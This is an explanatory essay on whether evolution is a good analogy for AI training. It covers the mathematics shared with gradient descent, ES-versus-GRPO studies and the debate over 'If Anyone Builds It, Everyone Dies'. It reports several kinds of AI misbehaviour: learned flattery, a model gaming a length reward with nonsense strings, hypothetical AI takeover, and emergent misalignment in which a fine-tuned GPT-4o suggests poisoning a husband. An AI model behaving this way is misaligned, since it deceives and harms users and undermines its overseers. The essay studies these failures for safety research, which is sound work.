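
1 / (1 + e^(−Δf)) ≈ 1/2 + Δf/4

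The genome moves by m if the mutant wins and stays put otherwise. The expected change in the first coordinate is therefore the average of m₁ times the chance of winning:

E[m₁ × (1/2 + (3m₁ + 4m₂)/4)] = (1/2)E[m₁] + (3/4)E[m₁²] + E[m₁m₂] = 0 + 0.0075 + 0

The same calculation gives 0.01 for the second coordinate. The expected step is (0.0075, 0.01), which is 0.0025 times the gradient. (Using the exact logistic curve makes it about 6% shorter.)

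The random part is much larger. The mutant wins about half the time, so the average squared change in each coordinate is about 0.01/2 = 0.005. The square root of that is about 0.07, which is seven to nine times the expected change. About 40% of the mutants that win are less fit than their parents.

Selection still works because the expected steps add up while the random ones partly cancel. If the slope stayed the same for 10,000 comparisons, the expected movement would be (75, 100), and chance would typically move each coordinate by only about 7. But after 100 comparisons, the expected movement would be (0.75, 1), and chance would typically move each coordinate by about 0.7.

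A coordinate with no effect on fitness has an expected change of zero, but it drifts randomly as far as the others do. The result therefore describes the average over many hypothetical histories, and in any one of them much of the genome may be due to chance. Human evolution happened only once, so humans may have traits that selection did not favor.

### Where the assumptions fail

| Assumption | Real evolution | Training a network by gradient descent |
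|---|---|---|
| Fixed fitness function | Fails. Climates change, and fitness depends on rivals, prey and parasites that also evolve | Roughly holds within one stage of training. Fails if developers change the reward or the system trains against copies of itself |
| Continuous, fixed-length genome | Fails. DNA is a string of discrete letters, and genomes gain and lose stretches of it | Holds almost exactly for weights |
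| Mutations equally likely in every direction | Fails. Some changes to DNA are much commoner than others | Not needed, because the program calculates the gradient. Popular methods then rescale the step for each weight |
| Infinitesimal changes | Roughly holds for many mutations, but some have large effects | Fails. Steps are small but finite |
| Population of one or two | Fails, though the other versions repair this | Holds for a typical training run |
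| No mixing of genomes | Fails for sexual species, and for bacteria that swap genes. The version with mixing repairs this | Holds for a typical training run |

Most of the assumptions simplify evolution rather than AI training. The model also leaves out mate choice, genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome, and everything that happens within a lifetime, such as learning and culture. The proof therefore relates gradient descent to a simplified evolution, while the evidence about contraception comes from real evolution. Someone who argues from human desires to AI also needs a reason to think that the simplified process would have produced the same desires.

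### Whether "equivalent" is the right word

Critics have objected to calling this result an equivalence even when all its assumptions hold, partly because of step size. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, the *learning rate*. The derivation determines the direction of the average step but not its length, which depends on how selection works. In the worked case, the learning rate is close to 0.0025 while the slope is gentle. If the slope were ten times as steep, the expected step would be only about three times as long, because a mutant already almost certain to win gains little from being fitter. Under the strictest rule that Whitelam and colleagues consider, which rejects every change that raises the error, the expected step's length does not depend on the slope's steepness.

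The other objection is that the noise differs. In practice, engineers use *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the noise comes from the choice of examples. Suppose increasing either of two weights helps with the same half of the examples and hurts with the other half, so that the average slope for each is zero. Each batch will push both weights up or both down, whereas in the selection model they wander independently.

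Defenders reply that a more realistic model could include an environment that changes from one generation to the next, which would make some traits fluctuate together too. They also point out that engineers already use many variants of gradient descent with different rules for step size, and they doubt that the choice of variant affects the conclusions people draw from evolution. The critics answer that engineers keep inventing variants because some learn faster and some reach different solutions. They add that the gradient was bound to appear in the result. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any rule that favors improvements will follow it on average.

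The critics are right to object to the word "equivalent", because it suggests that any conclusion about one process can be transferred to the other, and the proof covers only the direction of the average step. The defenders may still be right that this is enough for some purposes, but each inference has to be checked separately.

### Training the same model both ways

Engineers can make part of that check directly by training copies of one model with an evolutionary method and with a gradient method. The evolutionary method in recent work is *evolution strategies* (ES). At each step, the program makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy on the task. It then moves the original weights by

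α × (1/N) × Σ zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, zᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the step. Noise that led to high scores counts positively and noise that led to low scores counts negatively. The usual rival is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers from a single network, compares their rewards, and uses gradients to make the better answers more likely.

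In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to adjust every weight in language models of up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 noisy copies per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over seven models, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points and GRPO by about 21.

Later work suggests that much of this gap came from how well GRPO was set up. Qiu and colleagues report that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored 37.3% with ES and at most 14.8% with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested the same model on the same puzzle and got 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. Across two models and four tasks, they found the methods within about four points of each other in seven of eight comparisons, usually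 with GRPO slightly ahead. In the eighth, GRPO scored 37.6% and ES scored 15.2%.

Networks with similar scores can be very different. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, first separately and then one after another. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row.

| Measure | Before training | ES | GRPO |
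|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, trained alone | 20.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, trained alone | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Chemistry, trained alone | 63.4 | 68.1 | 74.9 |
| Reading comprehension, trained alone | 83.7 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, after all four in turn | 77.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Following instructions, after all four in turn | 79.7 | 81.9 | 78.4 |
| Distance the weights moved, after all four in turn | 0 | 173 | 1.84 |

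ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO, and in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. Yet when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions, the mixtures worked about as well as the originals. Their explanation is the wandering coordinate of the worked case on a vast scale. Most directions in the space of weights barely affect the score, and ES drifts at random along all of them, while GRPO hardly moves along them. For a pure random walk, the expected squared distance is

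α²Td / N

where T is the number of steps and d the number of weights. With their settings of α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d of about 4 billion, 100 steps should move the weights by about 87 and 400 steps by about 173. They measured 87.3 after the first task and 173.0 after the fourth. So almost all of the movement is noise, and a tiny remainder does the learning.

Researchers disagree about whether the drift does harm. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it on an unrelated test of common sense during training. Accuracy on that test held steady under GRPO, but under ES it fell by about 10% from its best level and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that ES moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO, but their models generally kept their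 other abilities. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting to a small training set (Abdi and colleagues used 200 examples). They also reset the many weights that had changed only a little, and most of the improvement remained, which supports the idea that most of the drift has no effect.

The methods also differ in how varied a model's answers can be after training. Ba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, on school mathematics and tested it on six tasks. With one try per problem, GRPO averaged 47.1% and ES 45.9%. With 32 tries, only one of which had to be correct, ES averaged 80.4% and GRPO 77.0%, which was below the untrained model's 78.6%. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights, and on school mathematics ES typically matched GRPO at two tries. They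 suggest that GRPO concentrates on a few answers that already earn a reward, whereas ES favors weights whose neighbors also score well. This difference comes from noise of a practical size, so a proof about infinitesimal mutations could not have predicted it.

The result most relevant to arguments about what AI systems will want comes from a small experiment by Qiu and colleagues, who rewarded a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Under GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the reward also included a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behavior. Under ES, it kept answering in words without any such penalty, and its reward was at least as high. The experiment used one model and one simple reward, with four runs of each setting, so it is weak evidence that evolutionary methods resist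 this kind of failure in general. But it does show that training with two methods on the same reward can lead to similar scores and different behavior.

None of these experiments reproduces natural selection. ES combines the noise from all 30 copies instead of selecting one copy, and every model had already done most of its learning through ordinary gradient training.

### From local search to desires

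The shared mathematics supports conclusions about *local search*, which compares a point only with others close to it. Neither process will go through a long run of worse results because a better one lies beyond them. Both tend to improve whatever steadily affects the score, as long as the steps are small and the slope lasts long enough to outweigh the noise. Neither can distinguish between two designs that score the same and whose small variations also score the same.

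That last point supports the contraception argument's premise that selection for a result doesn't guarantee a desire for it. The chatbot trained to admit ignorance could have ended up aiming at honesty or at high ratings. If both versions gave identical answers throughout training, and small changes to their weights had identical effects on the score, the equations would apply to both in the same way.

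But the equations contain only a position, a score and a slope, with no term for a desire. We can't use them to predict which of the two versions training is likely to produce, or what either would do once its aim and the score diverged. Both depend on how weights give rise to behavior, on the training data and on where the search began.

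## Finding the unstated assumptions in a mapping

The equations that natural selection shares with gradient descent have no term for a desire, so anyone who argues from human desires to the desires of an AI system has to add further premises. Writers often leave some of these out because they seem too obvious to mention. Four checks on the two-column table help to find them:

1. *A role with no counterpart.* Go through everything that the explanation in the source mentions, and look for its partner in the target.
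2. *A word that changes meaning.* Replace each important word with a definition, separately in each column. If the definitions differ, the columns may share only a word.
3. *A causal step that nobody has checked.* Ask what makes each step happen in the source, and whether the same cause operates in the target.
4. *A relation that is too general.* Ask what else the relation covers. If it also holds in cases that turned out well, it can't by itself show that the target will turn out badly.

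### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of the evolution argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they use squirrels to explain the reasoning.

A squirrel hoards nuts because it has a compulsion to do so. In principle, a squirrel could want only to pass on its genes, and store nuts as part of a plan to survive until the mating season. It would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating, but its ancestors had to survive winters without one. Natural selection therefore favored an instinct that happened to work. The human taste for sugar has a similar history. It was easier for genes to link sweetness to an existing reward system than to build a concept of nutrition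 and attach the reward to that. Before fast food existed, sweet foods were usually nutritious, so sweetness served as a *proxy* for nutrition. Nutrition was in turn a proxy for reproductive success.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works in much the same way, because it tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behavior. For example, training often rewarded flattery, and some chatbots now seem to have something like a basic drive to flatter. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, without appealing to instincts, that even a system with one coherent goal could end up with the wrong one, because the training data fit "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you were helpful" equally well. The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Barnett, Erdil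 and Besiroglu (2025) quote this passage in their critical reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

The relation that the squirrel and the taste for sugar share can be written like this:

CAUSE[EASIER TO BUILD(drive toward a proxy, drive toward the goal), FAVORS(selection, drive toward a proxy)]

The analogy claims that the relation still holds when gradient descent replaces selection. The point about ambiguous training data concerns only AI, so it doesn't depend on the analogy.

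### Learning that dies with each generation

Some people also use human history to predict that AI systems' abilities will suddenly increase. Evolution improved human brains slowly, and then people developed civilization in a tiny fraction of the time that had taken. By analogy, they expect a *sharp left turn*, in which training produces something inside an AI system that learns much faster than gradient descent can teach it. Pope attributes the human jump to a cause that has no counterpart in AI training.

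In most animals, he argues, each generation learns a great deal, and its learning dies with it. Only the genes get through, and selection changes those very slightly. Human culture allowed part of each generation's learning to reach the next. Pope estimates the effect by supposing that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

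Evolution makes one update per generation. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation, so Pope concludes that it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Treating a half-second of brain activity and a generation of selection as equal units is very rough, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still be about 100 times as fast.

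On this account, the jump happened because an enormous waste ended, and it required no sudden improvement in brains. AI developers have no comparable waste to end. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the weights keep what the network learns. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before, so even perfect reuse of earlier work would add comparatively little. To repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out what the developer wanted, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to a car company that uses land mines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about their own cars.

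Some readers ask whether newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, now fill the missing row. Such a model may take a very large number of steps for each update to its weights. One reply is that training can reward or penalize the steps themselves, whereas natural selection can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The weights, including whatever they contain about human values, also persist from one chain to the next. This reply is convincing about training but less so about use, because what a system works out during a task may be lost when the task ends. A system that could pass its results on to later systems would have something like a culture. The size of the resulting jump would depend on how much useful learning is now lost, which we can't estimate from human history.

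Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly, for instance if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. He thinks these mechanisms should be judged on evidence from AI. His argument also depends on culture being the only cause of the human jump. If changes in the brain contributed much, they might have a counterpart in AI that his table leaves out.

### One word with two meanings

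Pope also objects to the words "trained" and "deployed". The contraception argument seems to treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. But nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. People learn throughout their lives, so Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of nearly the same system on different data. Replacing the words with their definitions makes the human case much less alarming. It is like training one network on one dataset and a fresh copy on another, then finding that the two behave differently, which isn't evidence about what a single trained network will do when its surroundings change.

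The confusion arises because "humans" means the genome in the first half of the story and living people in the second. The innate rewards are still much the same in both environments, since babies are still born liking sweet things, but the things that can trigger those rewards have changed. The human case can still support a narrower inference, that a reward that worked well with one set of experiences may produce unwanted behavior with another. This would matter to a developer who reuses an old reward signal in a new training run.

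"Gene" also has two meanings. It can mean a stretch of DNA or an inherited trait, whatever carries that trait. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir argues that people who could move their minds onto computers would have no reason to keep their DNA, and that the connection between human wishes and genetic fitness would then break entirely. That break follows only if fitness means making copies of DNA. But animals generally don't make extra copies of the genome in every cell, though doing so would burden many of them very little. Human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. Selection favors traits that lead to more offspring with the same traits. Whether a copied mind would count as offspring depends on how one extends the definition, so the example doesn't clearly show people abandoning fitness.

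An analogy can use the word "goal" in two senses without saying so. Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, as an example of how human tastes diverged from what evolution selected for. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that the example treats eating energy-rich food as evolution's goal, whereas the rest of the argument treats reproduction as the goal. Overeating can damage health and fertility, so if the goal is reproduction, sucralose brings people closer to it.

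Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, uses the same looseness to argue the other way. People say that farmers breed cows for milk, although every generation of cows descends from cows that reproduced. By the same standard, evolution selected humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and humans do care about most of those things. This is a fair criticism of a double standard, but it can make it too easy to find a match between goal and result, because anyone can look at what people want and then add it to the list of things selection was "for". A writer can avoid this by describing the goal before looking at the result.

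Some critics object that evolution has no goal. Defenders correctly answer that gradient descent has none either, and add that the engineers correspond at most to an imaginary alien who put the first living thing on Earth and left. The comparison between the two processes therefore still holds, but the engineers' intentions have no counterpart in evolution. Critics also deny that humans have failed by evolution's standard, since there are now vastly more people than there were hunter-gatherers, and most people want there to be future generations like themselves. Defenders can reply that people have far fewer children than they could. Both descriptions are correct, but neither settles how much success would count as alignment.

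### Instincts before concepts

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, proxies were easier to build because the ancestors of squirrels and humans had to act before they could understand. Pope questions whether this cause operates in AI. According to a summary of his post *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he thinks ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness (a measure of reproductive success that includes help given to relatives), so evolution couldn't attach a reward to it. Modern AI systems, by contrast, learn about human values during training.

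By the time ratings and rewards shape a chatbot's answers, it already has some representation of honesty and helpfulness from human writing, whereas the ancestral squirrel had no representation of winter. This difference weakens the analogy with instincts. It weakens the point about ambiguous data much less, because a network that has the concept of being helpful also has the concept of seeming helpful, and ratings may not distinguish between them.

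A related objection is that evolution produces only plans for brains, in the form of genomes. A plan that made every adult want one highly abstract thing, regardless of upbringing, might not be possible. If it isn't, evolution's failure to find one shows very little about how hard it would be to shape a brain directly. That failure might show that engineers would fail to produce the right goals if they specified only a network's layout and training settings, but engineers also choose the data and the rewards.

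Barnett and colleagues make this objection too, and compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The specific habits of the final network would be hard to predict from the first algorithm's objective. They think gradient descent has more in common with human learning, which also changes the connections that determine behavior, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for." In their example, a person who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

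Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, they point out that natural selection had to encode everything in a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. They think this partly explains why some people are truly honest and friendly. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and a few genes could more easily make them real friends than encode a complete guide to deception. Gradient descent has room for enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it can make a system sound friendly without making it friendly.

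Barnett and colleagues infer from the same difference that an AI's motives will follow its training more closely, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer that they are less likely to resemble human kindness. Both conclusions could be true, since a network could follow its training closely and learn only to sound kind. Neither the history of evolution nor the lending example can show which kind of result is more common. The lending example also relies on an unstated step. Children usually want the approval of the people around them, and they are born with brains that make this likely. Barnett and colleagues would need to identify something in a network that has the same effect, or show that training succeeds without it.

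### Replacing evolution with a designer

One reconstruction of the argument avoids several of these objections by replacing evolution with an imaginary intelligent designer, Ev, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted to make humans with high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn within a lifetime and chose their innate rewards sensibly, making injuries painful so that people would avoid them and sweet food pleasant so that people would eat it. After testing her humans on the African savannah and adjusting the settings, she let them run without intervening again.

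This analogy uses the genome-as-code mapping, with Ev in the programmers' place. The long period without intervention corresponds to a future in which advanced AI systems act on their own and invent new technology. Much of what happened next would have surprised Ev. People came to care intensely about the position of Jupiter and the details of their tattoos. Some disliked the drives she had given them and changed those drives, taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger or Adderall to improve their attention. The drive to explore, which she meant for the local landscape, now keeps people indoors exploring video games.

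This version avoids the objection about the sharp left turn because it makes no claim about how fast abilities grow. It also avoids the objections that evolution has no goal and produces only plans for brains, because Ev has a goal and chooses a learning algorithm and rewards as programmers do. Its suitably modest conclusion is that programmers who carefully design an AI's rewards should still expect surprises about what it ends up caring about.

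Pope's claim about separate training runs still partly applies to the reconstruction. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it, so modern tastes come from new training and not from applying an old taste to a new situation. The ice cream example works better for AI systems that keep learning after release. People who start taking Ozempic in middle age are a better match for a system that has finished most of its training, although they are still learning too.

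Two of Pope's three conditions for repeating the human case also remain. Ev's rewards depend on pain, sweetness and the like, never on fitness itself, whereas a developer can reward the behavior they want, as far as people can recognize it. Ev also never steps in when people learn something she wouldn't have liked. The reconstruction's reply is that developers may eventually let AI systems act without detailed human approval, which readers should judge as a forecast about developers.

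Using an imaginary source creates a further difficulty. People do have these drives, but no one designed them with foresight, so nobody knows how many surprises a careful designer would have avoided. Ev's failure to think of ice cream is part of the story, and the argument treats it as typical.

### The argument without evolution

Other defenders say that evolution is only one instance of an abstract argument about optimization. Adjusting a system with very many parts until it scores well doesn't reveal how it does so, so nobody can tell from the score alone how it will behave in situations unlike those in training. Doomimir gives two examples from breeding experiments. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae instead of having fewer young. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay less.

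The abstract argument withstands nearly all the objections above, and critics of the analogy mostly accept it. It doesn't depend on genomes, generations or the savannah, and its conclusion is only that a good score doesn't prove good aims. That is no reason to think bad aims are likely. The same argument applies to breeding dogs for friendliness, even though the results there were fairly good.

Soares separates two claims of very different strength in an earlier post, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He hopes nobody will dispute that humans regularly sacrifice genetic fitness for other things they value. His more controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Even if both claims are true, someone still has to show that training will give AI systems such objectives.

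Doomimir tries to fill this gap by supposing that a survivable future requires specifying 100 bits of information about an AI's goals. Each bit halves the possibilities, so a goal chosen at random would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of meeting the specification. Nothing in evolution supports the figure of 100, and training doesn't choose goals at random. Simplicia replies that the range of acceptable goals may be wider than he thinks, and that developers can supply as much supervision as they like, while natural selection gave feedback only on which genes spread. Doomimir thinks all this supervision might supply only a few bits. They disagree about how much training narrows the possibilities, which the abstract argument doesn't settle.

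Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, states a stronger version without evolution in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

1. Training for success tends to produce minds with many complex internal forces that balance one another in the training situations.
2. Current AI systems show many signs of such forces, including strange drives that nobody intended.
3. Developers' fixes seem to hide these forces without removing their causes. A system may behave well until users switch to Portuguese, for example.

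The second and third steps are claims about AI, so engineers can check them without knowing any biology. Bensinger still uses evolution to illustrate the first step. He thinks it shows that the link between what training rewards and what a much smarter mind finally pursues is "complex and contingent by default". That is a reasonable lesson from human history, but it is much weaker than the book's conclusion.

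*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of the book, suggests another way to check whether a premise is needed. The book emphasizes that engineers *grow* modern AI systems through training rather than *craft* them by hand. But Collier recalls that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to craft AI. At the time, he argued that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If a conclusion stays the same when a premise is reversed, the premise may not support it, or the writer may have two separate arguments that each need their own evidence.

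Collier also thinks the book's argument depends on an unstated assumption of a *fast takeoff*, a sudden rise from below human ability to far above it. Otherwise developers would have many chances to learn from their mistakes, not just one. Yudkowsky denies that his case depends on this, and Bensinger explains why with an analogy. A general who receives one new soldier a day grows stronger gradually, but his good behavior while he is too weak to stage a coup doesn't show what he will do once he could succeed. The analogy shows that slow growth isn't enough for safety, but it replaces the assumption about speed with the assumption that what people learn from weak systems won't carry over well to strong ones. Barnett and colleagues reject that assumption. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, and developers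 can still find and correct problems.

### Which differences count

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's analogy by listing things that AI developers can do and evolution couldn't. They can watch a system in many situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can shape individual minds in detail, look inside them to a limited extent, and train away any general desire for power.

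One defense is that a difference matters only if it affects the step that the analogy supports. On this reading, the evolution analogy supports only the claim that a single, uninterrupted training run links training to preferences in a complicated and poorly understood way. The rest of the book's case uses other premises: some of the resulting problems are hard to detect, some are hard to fix, and others may appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time or built new AIs. Watching a system in many situations and looking inside it affect whether developers can detect problems, but not what happens during the uninterrupted run.

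The principle is sound, and it matches Bartha's rule that a difference is critical only if the explanation depends on it. It works less well against MacAskill's whole list, because detailed shaping and the choice of what to reward are both part of a training run and so are relevant to the disputed step. Critics of the defense add that the book never distinguishes so carefully between one run and the whole process of development. A writer using this defense should say beforehand which step the analogy supports. Doomimir declares that the differences between gradient descent and natural selection aren't relevant to the morals he draws, but without stating a step, he could say that about any difference.

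The defense also limits what the analogy can support. If evolution supports only the first step, it can't add confidence to the later ones, and the prediction that everyone will die depends on those. MacAskill presses this point in his answer to Bensinger, where he agrees that the risk is serious but asks how anyone can be so sure that present work and help from future AI systems won't be enough.

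The table lists the assumptions. Some critics also think direct evidence about AI now outweighs any analogy, but the evidence in the last column would be useful whether or not they are right.

| Assumption | Who accepts it | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI development wastes learning as animal generations did | People who predict a sharp left turn from human history need it, and Pope rejects it | How much systems improve when they can pass on what they work out during use |
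| Modern humans are like one trained system in new surroundings | The contraception argument needs it, and Pope rejects it | Comparing a network with fixed weights in new situations with a fresh network trained on them |
| Evolution had one definite goal | Yudkowsky and Soares use it as a way of speaking, and Simplicia describes the goal differently | Mostly a choice of description, so check whether the conclusion survives other choices |
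| Drives toward proxies are easier to build than drives toward the goal | Yudkowsky and Soares accept it for animals and AI, and Pope doubts it for AI | Whether a network that already represents honesty learns to be honest or only to please its raters |
| Adjusting every weight makes motives follow training closely | Barnett and colleagues accept it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect imitation without real friendliness | Training networks directly and through a few settings, then comparing their behavior in new situations |
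| A good training score doesn't reveal a system's aims | Nearly everyone, including critics of the analogy | Networks with equal scores that behave differently elsewhere |
| Training is very unlikely to produce good aims | Yudkowsky and Soares accept it, and Barnett and colleagues reject it | How the aims of many systems vary with their data and rewards |
| Lessons from weak systems won't be enough for strong ones | Bensinger accepts it, and MacAskill and Barnett and colleagues doubt it | Whether fixes made on one generation of systems still work on more capable ones |

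## Turning an unknown relation into a prediction and reading the result

After listing the evidence that would bear on an assumption, someone still has to say which result would support it and which would count against it. Benjamin Franklin came close to doing this in 1749, when he wondered whether pointed metal rods would attract lightning.

In a note that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Franklin lists twelve ways in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" he worked with in the laboratory. For instance, both give light of the same color, move swiftly in crooked lines, pass through metals, make a crack, kill animals and leave a smell of sulfur. Points attract the fluid, but Franklin wrote that he didn't know whether they also attract lightning. He thought it probable, since the two agreed in every way they could yet be compared, and he called for a test: "Let the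 experiment be made."

In Hesse's terms, Franklin had twelve positive rows and one neutral row. He knew of no causal link between the twelve and the one, and a smell of sulfur is no obvious reason to expect attraction to points. But an experiment could fill in the neutral row directly, regardless of how much weight the other twelve carried. In a letter of October 1752, *Electrical Kite*, Franklin wrote that papers from Europe often mentioned the experiment's success with pointed iron rods on high buildings, and that it had also succeeded in Philadelphia with a silk kite. This showed that points draw electricity from clouds, a slightly weaker result than showing that they attract a stroke of lightning.

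Franklin was just as open about what he couldn't explain. In a 1755 letter, printed in *Benjamin Franklin's Experiments* (1941), he describes lowering a cork ball into an electrified silver can. The inside of the can did not attract the cork, although the outside would have. He wrote that he did not know the reason, and that admitting ignorance is the most likely way to get information. Priestley's later argument about hollow charged spheres starts from the same kind of observation.

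The comparison of atoms with tuning forks also led to a prediction, but a much looser one. If atoms vibrate as simple sounding bodies do, the frequencies of the light they emit should be whole-number multiples of one lowest frequency. In 1871 the physicist George Johnstone Stoney found that three of hydrogen's four main visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. On the same scale, the fourth lies at 30.24. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fits all four:

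frequency ∝ 1/4 − 1/n², for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

Multiplying the four values by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32, so the three whole numbers were an accident of arithmetic. The acoustic analogy didn't limit the size of the whole numbers or specify how many lines had to fit. A physicist could therefore attribute a line that didn't fit to a second vibration and keep looking, and physicists followed the analogy for many years before giving it up.

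### The parts of a prediction

A writer can avoid this looseness by filling in six entries before the experiment. The table gives all six for Franklin, who left some unstated.

| Part | Franklin's case |
|---|---|
| The relation | ATTRACTS(pointed metal, electrical fluid) |
| The correspondences | Electrical fluid → lightning. Pointed metal in the laboratory → a pointed iron rod on a high building |
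| The causal link it depends on | None known. The two agree in twelve other ways |
| The range of systems covered | Thunderclouds in general |
| The expected observation | Someone can draw sparks from the rod when a thundercloud passes over |
| The result that would count against it | No sparks, although the cloud is producing lightning and the same rod works in the laboratory |

The last entry needs the most care, because an experiment can fail for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as a broken rod. The range matters nearly as much, because without it a defender can answer any failure by saying the claim was about some other kind of system.

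### How far one result should move an opinion

A good test is one on which two mappings disagree. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.8 under mapping A and 0.4 under its rival, mapping B. If the result occurs, the odds between them change like this:

new odds = old odds × 0.8/0.4 = old odds × 2

Someone who thought A and B equally likely should now favor A by two to one, or about 67%. Someone who gave A only a 10% chance should move to about 18%. Although the prediction came true, the change is modest because the result was also fairly likely under B. If its probability under B had been 0.04, the odds would have shifted by a factor of 20. If it had been 0.8 under both, the odds would not have changed.

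The opposite result would change the odds more. Its probability is 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B, so it would cut the odds of A against B to a third of their previous value.

Five results that each double the odds multiply them by 32, but only if the results are independent. Five runs of one model on the same data provide little more evidence than one run. The odds also compare only A with B, and both could be wrong. The probabilities have to be chosen before the experiment, because a person who already knows the result can usually find a reading of the analogy that makes that result look likely.

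### A prediction from human learning

As an alternative to evolution, Barnett and colleagues compare gradient descent with human learning. One relation that someone might carry over is that narrow practice changes narrow habits. A translator who grows careless about commas doesn't usually become cruel to strangers as well. Barnett and colleagues don't commit themselves to this prediction, but it is a natural one to draw from the comparison:

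- *Relation.* Practicing one task changes a person's habits in that task and leaves most other habits alone.
- *Correspondences.* The person corresponds to a chatbot that has finished its usual training, practice to fine-tuning on one task, and habits to the kinds of answer the chatbot gives.
- *Causal link.* Learning alters what the task exercises and little else.
- *Range.* Large chatbots, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.
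- *Expected observation.* A chatbot trained to write faulty code will write faulty code and answer questions on other subjects as before.
- *Result against it.* The chatbot gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects much more often than a copy trained on sound code.

Human learning also suggests a rival mapping. A child who gets praise for bullying may learn to be a bully in general, so training a model on one kind of bad act might change something more like character. The *habit mapping* and the *character mapping* lead to different predictions about the faulty code, which makes it a good test.

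Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues ran this test in 2025 without setting out to. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they were studying how well models can describe their own behavior. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, so they looked further. It refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but when a message said the user had had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly harmful answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

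The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes controls that rule out several simple explanations. A copy trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment of this kind, so coding practice alone wasn't responsible. A model trained on only 500 different examples showed little. The insecure-code model also rejected harmful requests much more often than a "jailbroken" model, one whose training had removed its refusals, so it hadn't simply lost its own refusals.

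Other researchers have found the effect with other data. Quanta Magazine reports that models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a separate replication in which training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extends the finding to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to models without safety training.

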